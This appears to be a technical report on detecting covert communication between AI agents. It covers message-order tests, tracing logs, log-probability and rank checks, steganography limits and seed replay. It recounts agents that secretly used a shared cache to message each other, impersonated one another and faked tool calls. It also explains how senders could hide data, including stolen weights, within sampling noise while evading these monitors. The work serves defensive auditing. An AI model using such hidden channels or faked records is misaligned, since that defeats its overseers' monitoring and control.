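| 5 | 120 | 600 | about 70 |
| 6 | 720 | 3,600 | about 180 |
| 8 | 40,320 | about 200,000 | about 1,300 |
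| 10 | 3,628,800 | about 18 million | about 13,000 |

Few systems will repeat a task 13,000 times when it has ten messages that can be sent in any order. The auditor can instead check each of the 45 pairs of messages, for example to see whether message 3 comes before message 7 more often than it should. About 70 repetitions are enough to detect that one message now precedes another 80% of the time instead of 50%, even after correcting for 45 tests. This check misses a sender that alternates between one order and its exact reverse, because each message in a pair still comes first half the time. But any three repetitions from that sender must include two identical orders, which would almost never happen if an honest sender ordered ten messages at random.

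### What tracing systems record

Many companies trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that describes each operation as a *span*. A span has a start time and an end time, and can have a parent span, usually the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has the status "Development", adds fields for AI agents, including identifiers for the agent, the conversation and the model's response.

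These identifiers let an auditor group the messages of one conversation, but they don't number them. The chat history that the model received is the field that comes closest to recording the order in which the model read the messages, because it is a list. In OpenTelemetry, an operator has to switch this field on.

A parent link also records less than the happened-before relation. If A writes a summary after reading reports from B, C and D, the parent of A's call may be the planning agent's call that assigned the summary. The trace then shows who asked for the summary but not which reports A had read. The log needs a separate link from A's call to each report to record that order.

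### Reconstructing 70,000 messages

The METR investigation shows how much of the order of events can be reconstructed afterwards, and how much work that takes. Wijk and colleagues had two main records: a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the cache that served as the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI stated that it couldn't reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget.

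The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming every step took equally long. To check this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so this check is weak evidence of the method's accuracy in stretches of transcript where they are rare.

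The agents posted about 63,000 messages to the board, not counting files, in roughly five days, an average of one every seven seconds. An estimated time that is off by 12 seconds often isn't enough to tell whether an agent looked at the board just before or just after a particular message appeared.

The contents of the transcripts are better evidence. Each transcript keeps one agent's actions in order, and a message links the transcript of the agent that wrote it to the transcript of the agent that read it, as in the second part of Lamport's definition. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on such links. In a random sample of 100 messages, an AI system searching the transcripts found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six more, it found the probable agent but not the action.

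Some of those six came from transcripts that ended too early. Two came from an agent whose container, the isolated environment it ran in, had been reset. The reset erased the recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory but left its messages on the board, and the agent later noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Sequence numbers stored outside the container would have marked each of these gaps.

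Matching reads to writes was less complete. The investigators had a model pick out the five most important writes and ten most important reads in each section of a transcript. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above the number on the board. They suspect that much of the excess is messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for instance because they were too long. A sender's record can therefore contain messages that no receiver saw.

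Files were easier to put in order because the agents had split them into numbered pieces for their own use. The numbers also helped the investigators work out which pieces were missing. The investigators identified 5,855 files from more than a million entries and fully decoded 4,489 of them.

The names on the messages were less reliable, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages. A signature ties a message to the holder of a key, but it doesn't show when the holder sent the message or what the holder had read by then.

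The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either. In at least 96 of them, agents had faked tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, but they point out that more skilful fakes would be harder to find. They also left most of the analysis to AI systems, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The work took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in API credits.

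OpenAI had given these agents no permitted way to write to one another, so better records of their permitted messages would not have helped much. All 1,200 agents would have looked concurrent in such a record. To establish which agents could have influenced which others, the operator would also have had to number every read and write of the shared cache.

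## What log-probabilities and sampling settings add

An auditor who tests the length, timing or order of messages needs honest traffic to compare them with. With log-probabilities, the auditor can instead compare each token the sampler picked with the other tokens it could have picked at that position.

### Surprisal, entropy and top alternatives

Suppose A has written "The build has", and its model gives five words a chance of coming next: "passed" 50%, "failed" 25%, "finished" 12.5%, and "stalled" and "crashed" 6.25% each. The *surprisal* of a token is its log-probability without the minus sign. Servers usually return natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. In bits, the five words have surprisals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. *Entropy* is the average surprisal when the sampler follows the model's probabilities $p_j$:

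$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j=0.5\times 1+0.25\times 2+0.125\times 3+0.125\times 4=1.875\text{ bits}.$$

Entropy is zero where the model allows only one continuation and high where many are plausible.

Many servers can return the chosen token's log-probability along with a list of *top alternatives*, the most likely tokens at that position and their log-probabilities. vLLM limits this list to 20 tokens by default. The list may not include the chosen token, as Google notes for its own interface, so a log should store the chosen token's log-probability separately.

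Even 20 alternatives may be too few to calculate the entropy, which depends on the whole vocabulary. If the listed tokens add up to 98% and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the missing 2% contributes between 0.11 and 0.45 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, the uncertainty exceeds 300 bits, enough to hide most covert signals. The server has all the scores when it picks each token, so it could calculate the entropy then and store it as one extra number.

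### How the settings change the probabilities

*Temperature* $T$ changes each probability $p_j$ to

$$q_j=\frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/T}}.$$

Temperatures below 1 raise the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. *Top-p* does the same with the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The table applies each setting separately to the five words.

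| Next word | Model's own | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, $k=2$ | Top-p, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 50% | 74.4% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| failed | 25% | 18.6% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| finished | 12.5% | 4.7% | 0 | 14.3% |
| stalled | 6.25% | 1.2% | 0 | 0 |
| crashed | 6.25% | 1.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.88 bits | 1.12 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.38 bits |

When a server combines these steps, their order matters. After a temperature of 0.5, "passed" and "failed" together have 93% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.8 keeps only these two words, instead of the three it would keep if applied first.

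If A writes "failed", its log-probability is −1.39 before any adjustment, −1.68 after temperature scaling, −1.10 after top-k and −1.25 after top-p. An auditor who finds one of these values in a log can't interpret it without knowing which stage it comes from. By default, vLLM returns the raw value (here −1.39), and an operator has to switch to "processed" values to get the probabilities the sampler used.

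The software version also matters, because two logs with the same label can contain different quantities. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in August that vLLM's new engine couldn't return the adjusted probabilities, and wrote their own patch. vLLM also changed its "processed" mode at one point to return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p.

An auditor can't calculate a token's processed log-probability from its raw log-probability alone, because the temperature formula sums over the whole vocabulary. A log with only one value per token should store the processed log-probability, along with the sampling settings.

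### Testing a whole message

At each position $i$, let $I_i$ be the surprisal of the chosen token, $H_i$ the entropy, and $V_i$ the variance of the surprisal, which is its average squared distance from $H_i$. For the five words, $V_i$ is 1.11. The auditor adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total entropy and divides by the standard deviation:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i(I_i-H_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}.$$

In a long honest message, $Z$ is roughly normally distributed around zero and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. The dependence between words in a text doesn't bias the test, because the model calculates each entropy given all earlier tokens, so the difference $I_i-H_i$ averages zero whatever came before. If A splits a surname oddly ten times, this affects $Z$ less than it affects a count of mismatched tokens. After the first time, the model usually gives the same split a high probability, so the repeats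 add little surprisal.

Suppose a 1,000-token message has 100 positions with the same probabilities as the five words, while the other 900 tokens are practically certain. The expected total is 187.5 bits with a standard deviation of 10.5, so about 95% of honest messages fall between 167 and 208 bits. A sender that uses all five words equally often averages 2.8 bits per choice, for a total of about 280 bits and a $Z$ of 8.8. A total that high would almost never occur by chance.

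If this sender interferes at only 20 of the 100 positions, the total rises to about 206 bits. An alarm set at 2.33 standard deviations goes off for slightly more than a quarter of its messages. When ten messages are pooled, the excess grows to 185 bits but the standard deviation only to 33, so the same alarm almost always goes off.

The auditor should also look for totals that are too low. A sender that uses only "passed" and "failed", equally often, averages 1.5 bits per choice and gets a $Z$ of −3.6.

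Using the wrong probabilities can lead the auditor to suspect honest messages and clear covert ones. Suppose the server sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but the log contains raw values and no settings. Honest messages would then average 135 bits instead of the 187.5 that the auditor expects, giving them a $Z$ of about −5. A covert sender could use all five words equally often at 36 of the 100 positions, and its messages would score close to zero.

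### Perplexity filters and rank checks

*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. It is 3.7 for honest choices among the five words and 7.0 for the sender that uses all five equally often. A perplexity filter flags any message above a fixed limit and needs only one number per message. Google has a field for the average log-probability of a whole answer, which is enough to calculate perplexity.

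The filter doesn't subtract the entropy, which makes it simple but unreliable. If honest poems average 3 bits per token and honest code averages 0.3, their perplexities are 8 and about 1.2. A limit of 6 flags the honest poems but misses a program whose average surprisal has doubled, because its perplexity is only about 1.5. A separate limit for each kind of task helps, though agents often mix prose and code in one message.

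A *rank check* looks at how each chosen token ranked among the candidates by probability, and can find patterns that the total surprisal misses. Suppose a sender writes "passed" 71 times and "crashed" 29 times at the 100 positions. The surprisals add up to 187 bits, almost exactly the expected total. But an honest sampler would pick the most likely word about 50 times, the second about 25 times, the third 12 or 13 times, and the last two a combined 12 or 13 times. The chi-squared statistic for the difference is 68, far above the 1% threshold of 11.3. In ordinary text the probabilities change at every position, so the auditor calculates the expected count for each rank by adding up its probabilities over the whole message.

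Rank checks are especially useful when the server uses top-k. With $k=2$, a sampler that applies this setting correctly can never select "finished", even though its raw probability in the log would be an unremarkable 12.5%. A single such token is strong evidence that the recorded settings are wrong or that something other than the sampler chose it. The auditor should first check that the second and third candidates weren't almost tied, because a small numerical difference could have swapped them.

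### When the model itself is the sender

These tests compare the chosen tokens with the model's own probabilities. They can reveal an altered sampler, or a program that replaced tokens after the model computed its scores. They are much weaker at detecting a model that has learned to signal through its wording.

Suppose training has taught A's model to write "finished" whenever a secret bit is 1. When the bit is 1, the model may give that word a probability of 99%. The sampler then picks it in the normal way, with a surprisal of 0.01 bits, and $Z$ stays near zero because the signal is in the probabilities themselves.

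An auditor can look for this by scoring the same message with another model, such as an earlier version that is presumed honest. If that model assigns "finished" a probability of 12.5%, the word's surprisal under that model is 3 bits. But two honest models also assign different probabilities to the same words, so the auditor needs to know how much they usually differ.

Ordinary errors can raise a message's surprisal. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors. A model trained mostly on tidy text would probably assign these errors a high surprisal, even if they carry no signal. The auditor should therefore compare a message's surprisal with that of other messages from the same kind of agent.

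### Hidden information that follows the distribution

In principle, a sender can hide a signal in its choice of tokens while keeping each token's probability, given everything before it, the same as in honest sampling. No test of surprisals, perplexities or ranks can then detect the signal. Wang and Moulin (2007) call this perfectly secure in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. Cachin proved that it's possible if the distribution of innocent messages meets certain conditions.

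In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) use a weaker definition, in which the distributions may differ as long as no efficient program can tell them apart. They proved that this kind of hiding is possible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist. In a later version of the paper, they show that the sender must also be able to draw samples from the distribution of innocent messages. That is hard to do for ordinary human conversation, but a language model already samples from its own distribution.

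The entropy limits how much a sender can hide in this way. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for sources with limited memory, the number of hidden bits can approach the entropy of the source as messages get longer. In the example message, the sampler's choices could therefore carry at most about 187 bits, or 23 bytes. The limit falls to 112 bits at a temperature of 0.5, and to zero if the server always picks the most likely token. An operator can therefore reduce this channel by lowering the temperature, even without being able to detect it, though this makes the text less varied. The limit doesn't apply to a model that puts the signal into its own probabilities.

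Real senders may not match the distribution perfectly, and small errors add up. Suppose the relative entropy between covert and honest choices is 0.00001 nats per token. For one 1,000-token message the total is 0.01, so no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 7 percentage points. For 100 messages the total is 1, and the limit rises to 71 points. These limits are upper bounds, so a practical test may still miss the signal. If the match is exact, more traffic doesn't help, and the auditor needs evidence about the sampler's random draws.

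### What providers return

Log-probability data can show how a model split its text into tokens even when the interface doesn't return token IDs. OpenAI's API reference page *Chat* describes an entry for each token that contains its string, bytes and log-probability. If the model wrote "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING, the log contains two entries. The bytes are useful when a token contains only part of a character. OpenRouter's *ChatTokenLogprob* documents the same fields for a service that offers models from many companies. Google's *Class LogprobsResultCandidate* also has an optional field for the token ID, although Chatzi and colleagues had found no token IDs in Gemini's interface when they tested it.

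These records lack the actual log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, which an auditor would most like to see. OpenAI gives a token's actual log-probability only if the token was among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns −9999.0. Adding this placeholder to the total would count more than 14,000 bits of surprisal for a single token. It is safer to treat the value as unknown and calculate a minimum surprisal from the twentieth candidate's log-probability, if the log has it.

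Customers can't get log-probabilities from some of the newest models. According to OpenAI, customers can't request them from its GPT-6 models, or set the temperature or top-p, unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so a company that builds agents on either model depends on OpenAI for this evidence.

### Recomputing instead of storing

An auditor who has the token IDs, weights and settings can recompute log-probabilities by submitting the recorded input and output to vLLM as one prompt. vLLM can return log-probabilities for prompt tokens, and it ignores its cache for such a request and processes the whole prompt again.

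Independent random errors of 0.05 bits per token in the recomputed values add only about 1.6 bits of uncertainty to the total for a 1,000-token message. A consistent error of the same size shifts the total by 50 bits, almost five standard deviations in the example. Extreme disagreements on single tokens, like those that Yao and colleagues found, can also dominate the total, so the auditor should examine them separately.

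Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes a case with both kinds of error. After a vLLM upgrade, a training system received raw log-probabilities instead of the processed ones it expected, which shifted their average. Switching to processed log-probabilities removed the shift, but smaller differences remained. To match the earlier results, the engineers also had to change how the engine handled caching and weight updates, and calculate the final scores at higher numerical precision. Exact agreement is possible but laborious, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* shows. Engineers checked every low-level operation in two programs to make sure their results were identical to the last bit.

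Most surprisal tests work with approximate log-probabilities if the settings are right. A provider that keeps its old models and token logs can recompute these values, so it loses little by not storing them. Its customers and outside investigators usually don't have the weights, so they can run these tests only if someone saved the values when the model wrote the message.

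## Seeds and replay: checking each token choice afterwards

A sender can hide a message in its token choices and still match the model's probabilities exactly, so no test of surprisal or rank will detect it. But this sender picks tokens to encode its message, whereas an honest sampler picks them using random numbers generated from the seed. An auditor who has the seed can compute the token an honest sampler would have picked at each position and compare it with the token in the log.

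### How a seed fixes the draw

Suppose A has written "The build has", and after all sampling settings are applied, the next word has a 50% chance of being "passed", a 30% chance of being "failed" and a 20% chance of being "stalled".

*Inverse-transform sampling* lays the words end to end on a scale from 0 to 1. "Passed" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "failed" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "stalled" from 0.8 to 1. The sampler takes one random number and picks the word whose stretch contains it, so 0.62 gives "failed". Hugging Face's software and Ollama, another program for running language models, both use this method, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

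*Gumbel-max sampling*, which vLLM uses, takes a separate random number $u_j$ for every token in the vocabulary. It converts each one into noise $g_j=-\ln(-\ln u_j)$, adds the noise to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the largest sum:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_j\,(\ln p_j+g_j).$$

With the random numbers 0.30, 0.76 and 0.55, "failed" wins again.

| Next word | Log-probability | Noise | Sum |
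|---|---|---|---|
| passed | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| failed | −1.20 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| stalled | −1.61 | 0.51 | −1.10 |

This method picks each word with the right probability. The word with the largest sum also has the smallest value of $(-\ln u_j)/p_j$, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $p_j$. Since the three rates add up to 1, the word with a rate of 0.5 has the shortest waiting time, and is picked, half the time.

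Both methods are deterministic once the random numbers are known. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a formula computes each token's random numbers from the seed and the token's position in the message. Other samplers take the numbers one after another from a running generator. Ollama, for example, takes no random number when top-p leaves only one candidate. If an auditor's program takes one anyway, it uses the wrong numbers from then on, and the rest of an honest message looks wrong. The log therefore has to identify the sampler's exact code as well as the seed.

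### Replay in a single pass

Replay checks each token choice by giving the model the recorded prompt and output together. In one pass, the model computes the scores for every position, each based on the recorded tokens before it. The auditor then applies the sampling settings, regenerates the random numbers from the seed, and compares the token they produce at each position with the recorded one. A mismatch at one position does not affect the next. If the auditor instead generated the message again with the same seed, a single different token would change the text the model continues from, and the two versions would soon have little in common.

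A single pass also takes less processor time than generating the text, because the processor can work on many positions at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput at three to five times that of generation.

The 1,000-token message from the discussion of surprisal shows what the seed adds. It had 100 positions where the model chose among five words, and 900 where the next token was practically certain. Suppose a covert sender chooses among the five words with exactly the right probabilities, but according to a secret. At each of the 100 positions, its word matches the prescribed one by chance with probability

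$$0.5^2+0.25^2+0.125^2+2\times 0.0625^2\approx 0.34.$$

The auditor should therefore find about 66 mismatches. An honest message of this length typically has between 4 and 18, based on rates measured on four models. So the seed lets the auditor clearly identify a sender that no test of the probabilities can detect.

The stored text and the seed are not enough for replay. If A's model wrote "Hello" as Hel+lo, an auditor who re-encodes the text may get one token instead of two. Every later token then moves up one position, and the auditor checks it against the random number used for the token before it. The rest of the message looks as if the sampler had used the wrong seed. A different split with the same number of tokens does less damage, but the model in the replay still reads tokens that A never generated.

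The prompt has to be exact for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five companies that publicly offered Llama 3.1 8B. Answers from two of the companies diverged noticeably from the reference, probably in large part because those companies used an older chat template with an older system prompt. A log that stores only the list of chat messages would not record this difference.

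### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model adds up thousands of numbers to compute one score, and the order depends on the type of processor, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The same input can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server and in a later replay. This changes the choice of token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied.

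*Mixture-of-experts* models have another source of differences because they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token goes to. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert may take from one batch, so other customers' requests in the same batch can affect A's scores.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the replies in a tree that branches wherever replies with the same beginning diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had two continuations, and 0.2% had more. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own server, only 0.2% of the points branched.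 Most of the variation at OpenAI therefore probably came from the serving system, although one prompt is weak evidence.

*Batch-invariant* inference removes the largest of these causes by making each calculation's result independent of the batch size. On the same type of processor with the same software, a replay of an accurate log then matches exactly, so the auditor can treat any mismatch as suspicious.

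Deterministic inference is possible in 2026 but not yet routine. Batch-invariant inference requires new versions of low-level programs and slows every request, including those that don't need determinism. A server can also become deterministic by no longer batching requests as they arrive, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces throughput. They propose generating tokens quickly and then verifying them, which mainly slows the requests that need determinism. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because providers run the same model on different processors and software.

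A post on an engineer's blog, tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), warns that gateways between customer and provider can drop the seed from a request without returning an error. The log should therefore record the seed from the sampler rather than from the customer's request.

### How much fits inside the noise

Benign mismatches make hidden data harder to detect, and Rinberg and colleagues tried to measure by how much. They consider an attacker who has taken over a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary replies. A trusted system logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the model and code versions. A separate server then replays a random sample of the traffic, and the attacker can't predict which replies it will check. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including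 at least one of them.

For each token, the replay estimates a *fixed-seed likelihood*, the probability that the recorded seed would produce this token given the usual numerical noise:

$$L(t)=\Pr_{p}\,[\text{Sample}(p,\text{seed})=t].$$

Here $p$ stands for the model's probabilities, which vary slightly from one honest run to the next. For inverse-transform sampling, the researchers approximate this noise with a bell curve around the random number. In the three-word example, suppose the random number is 0.795 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01. The boundary between "failed" and "stalled" is at 0.8, half a standard deviation away. The likelihood is then 69% for "failed", 31% for "stalled" and practically zero for "passed", so the auditor has to accept either "failed" or "stalled". If the random number is 0.62, only "failed" is acceptable.

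This puts a limit on the hidden information. If the auditor accepts $|A_i|$ different tokens at position $i$, a sender that wants to avoid detection can hide at most

$$\sum_i \log_2|A_i|\ \text{bits}$$

in its choices. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice. With two choices at each, that allows about 20 bits in a 1,000-token message, compared with up to 187 bits for a sender that has to fool only tests of the probabilities.

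According to one of Rinberg and colleagues' proofs, the 20-bit figure holds when the seed is long, the random numbers for each token depend on the earlier tokens, and the attacker has little time to search for favourable replies. The paper also presents a stronger bound for servers that must ask a trusted system for each token's random numbers. But at the same values, the printed formula for that bound allows about 860 bits per message, so the formula probably contains a mistake. The researchers leave open how many near-ties an attacker could create by choosing unusual prompts.

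The likelihood estimate was imperfect in practice. For one model, about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. The method therefore also checks how highly the model ranked the token before the random draw. A token with a low likelihood counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top candidates (the top 8 in the main results) and "dangerous" if it isn't. With that cut-off, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits of information, whereas a free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16.

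The tests used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered them in up to 500 tokens each. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden information to under 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. If an attacker could otherwise send 16 bits per token, the remaining capacity is 0.08 bits per token, or 80 bits per 1,000-token message. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would be slow, but two messages would be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key. The check worked slightly less well with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, which are common in agent systems.

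The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 0.01, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The lower figure is more likely, because a graph of the results shows the rate per token in percent. For 1,000-token messages, a 1% rate means an average of ten false alarms per message, and a 0.01% rate means an average of one every ten messages. Even at the lower rate, an alarm triggered by a single dangerous token would be of little use for monitoring a busy system.

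### Measuring the distance from the prescribed token

Some mismatches are much harder to explain by noise than others. In the Gumbel-max example, "failed" had a sum of 0.09 and "passed" had −0.88. If the log contains "passed", numerical noise would have had to close a gap of 0.97. Karvonen and colleagues call this gap a margin and use it to score each token. The score is zero when the logged token matches the recomputed one. They cap large margins so that a few outliers don't dominate, then average the scores over many tokens.

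They wanted to find out whether a provider runs a model as advertised. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models, collecting about a million tokens for most settings, and changed one setting at a time. Over 98% of honest tokens matched exactly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B as the probability that a batch from the altered system scores worse than an honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

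| What differed from the stated settings | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits per number | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cached model state stored in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The first row is the most relevant to covert messages because a sampler with the wrong seed still follows the model's probabilities exactly, as an ideal covert sender does. The test distinguished this sampler from an honest one almost without error after 100 tokens.

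A sender that interferes rarely is harder to catch. The researchers simulated a software bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked one of the two leading candidates at random. On the same model, the average margin did not reveal this bug. A detection score that counted only the most extreme margins revealed it reliably with 10,000 tokens, or ten messages of 1,000 tokens each. Since different detection scores reveal different faults, the researchers recommend monitoring several at once.

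The honest batches came from several types of hardware, which widened the range of normal scores. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small change in temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested *activation fingerprints*, compressed records of the numbers inside the model. These detected the 4-bit weights after two tokens and didn't require a seed. But an attacker can write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards and store genuine fingerprints for it. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not how the sampler chose the tokens, so they can't replace the seed in a search for covert messages.

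The margin test requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run it themselves. The ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* describes it as a method for verifying open-weight models. The test also doesn't yet cover speculative decoding. To cover one common form, the log would need an extra field for each token, showing whether the server accepted a guessed token, replaced a rejected one or added one after accepting all the guesses.

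### Evidence from many responses

A patient sender can keep each message within the normal range, so an auditor has to combine evidence from many messages without raising more and more false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr developed a test for this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026). They first measured benign mismatches in 250 honest responses from each of four models, with up to 512 tokens per response.

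| Model | Mismatched tokens | Responses with a mismatch | Mean mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 75% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 87% | 5.54 |

So many honest responses contain a mismatch that raising an alarm at every one would be useless. The test instead counts only responses with a mismatch where the gap between the two leading candidates, after the sampler added its noise, was at least a certain size. Among honest tokens, 10 to 40% differed from the replay when the two candidates were almost tied, but fewer than 0.1% did when the gap was widest.

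The researchers set seven thresholds for this gap and kept a separate score for each. Every score starts at 1. Let $A_j$ be 1 if response $j$ contains a mismatch above the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the highest rate of such responses that the honest data make plausible. After each response, the score becomes

$$M_j=M_{j-1}\,[1+\lambda_j(A_j-q)],$$

where the weight $\lambda_j$ depends only on earlier responses. The test raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. As in the test of billed token counts, an honest sender's score doesn't grow on average, so the auditor can check it after every response for as long as the system runs. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, including the chance that the honest data were misleading.

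Suppose 10% of honest responses trigger one of the seven thresholds and the weight is 4. Each response that triggers it multiplies the score by 4.6, and every other response multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier for an honest sender is $0.1\times 4.6+0.9\times 0.6=1$. If a covert sender triggers the threshold in half its responses, each pair of responses multiplies the score by about 2.8, and the score passes 200 after about 11 responses. If the other six scores stay near zero, this one has to reach 1,400 to raise the alarm, which takes about 14 responses.

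The amount of calibration data limits how sensitive the test can be. The researchers used 125 honest responses to set the rates for each model. Even if none of them triggered a threshold, the test has to allow for 5.6% of honest responses triggering it. Ten times as many responses would bring this down to about 0.6%.

They then simulated two kinds of attacker, drawing 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. One attacker knew the model and its probabilities but not the seed, and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The test caught this attacker in every stream and raised no alarms on honest streams. The median number of responses before the alarm was 6 for Llama-3.2-3B, 9 for Qwen3-32B, 10 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

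The other attacker also knew the seed, so it could predict which changes would look like benign mismatches. The table gives the share of streams in which the test caught this attacker and the number of hidden bits per token.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
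| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |

The test failed almost completely on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest responses contain many mismatches even where the candidates are far apart. At 0.030 bits per token, the 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B could hide about 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit encryption keys. Four models are too few to tell whether the architecture causes the problem. The researchers treat benign noise as a property of each model together with its serving software.

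They also tried the older rule by Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This never caught the attacker who lacked the seed, because that attacker's tokens were all among the model's top candidates and so were classed only as suspicious. But it flagged between 98 and 100% of honest streams, because an honest sampler sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and a benign mismatch there is classed as dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine token classifications into an alarm, so these results are evidence against this use of their classifier more than against the classifier itself.

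These false alarms also suggest that the lower figure for the false-positive rate is right, at least for Llama-3.2-3B. In one comparison with that model, the rule flagged 98.4% of honest streams. Since each stream draws its responses at random from the same 250, this implies that only about four of those responses contained a dangerous token. Even if every token in those four were dangerous, false alarms would probably make up less than 2% of the roughly 52,000 tokens. One or two dangerous tokens in each would give a rate of around 0.01%, which is far more plausible for a rule that singles out rare tokens.

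The perfect record on honest streams is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 1,000 streams for a model reuse the same 250 responses. The servers also handled one request at a time, and a busy server might produce more mismatches. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration, so an agent system that takes on a new kind of task may need new calibration data. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-authored the two earlier papers, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another.

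A companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, is due to appear in December 2026. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, it adjusts the test so that the false-alarm rate per token is the same at predictable and unpredictable positions, and it adds a test for single responses. The error guarantee holds only if the data are tested once, so the method suits checking a particular message better than continuous monitoring.

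### What a matching replay leaves open

Replay is reliable only if the log matches what was sent. An attacker who controls the logging program can log the message that the seed produces and send B a different one. Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes to an entry, but not that the entry was false from the start. A separate record of what B received would expose the difference, unless the attacker controls that record too.

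Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no timing channel. A message can match its replay while the pauses between its tokens carry a secret, so the auditor still needs the tests for timing and message order.

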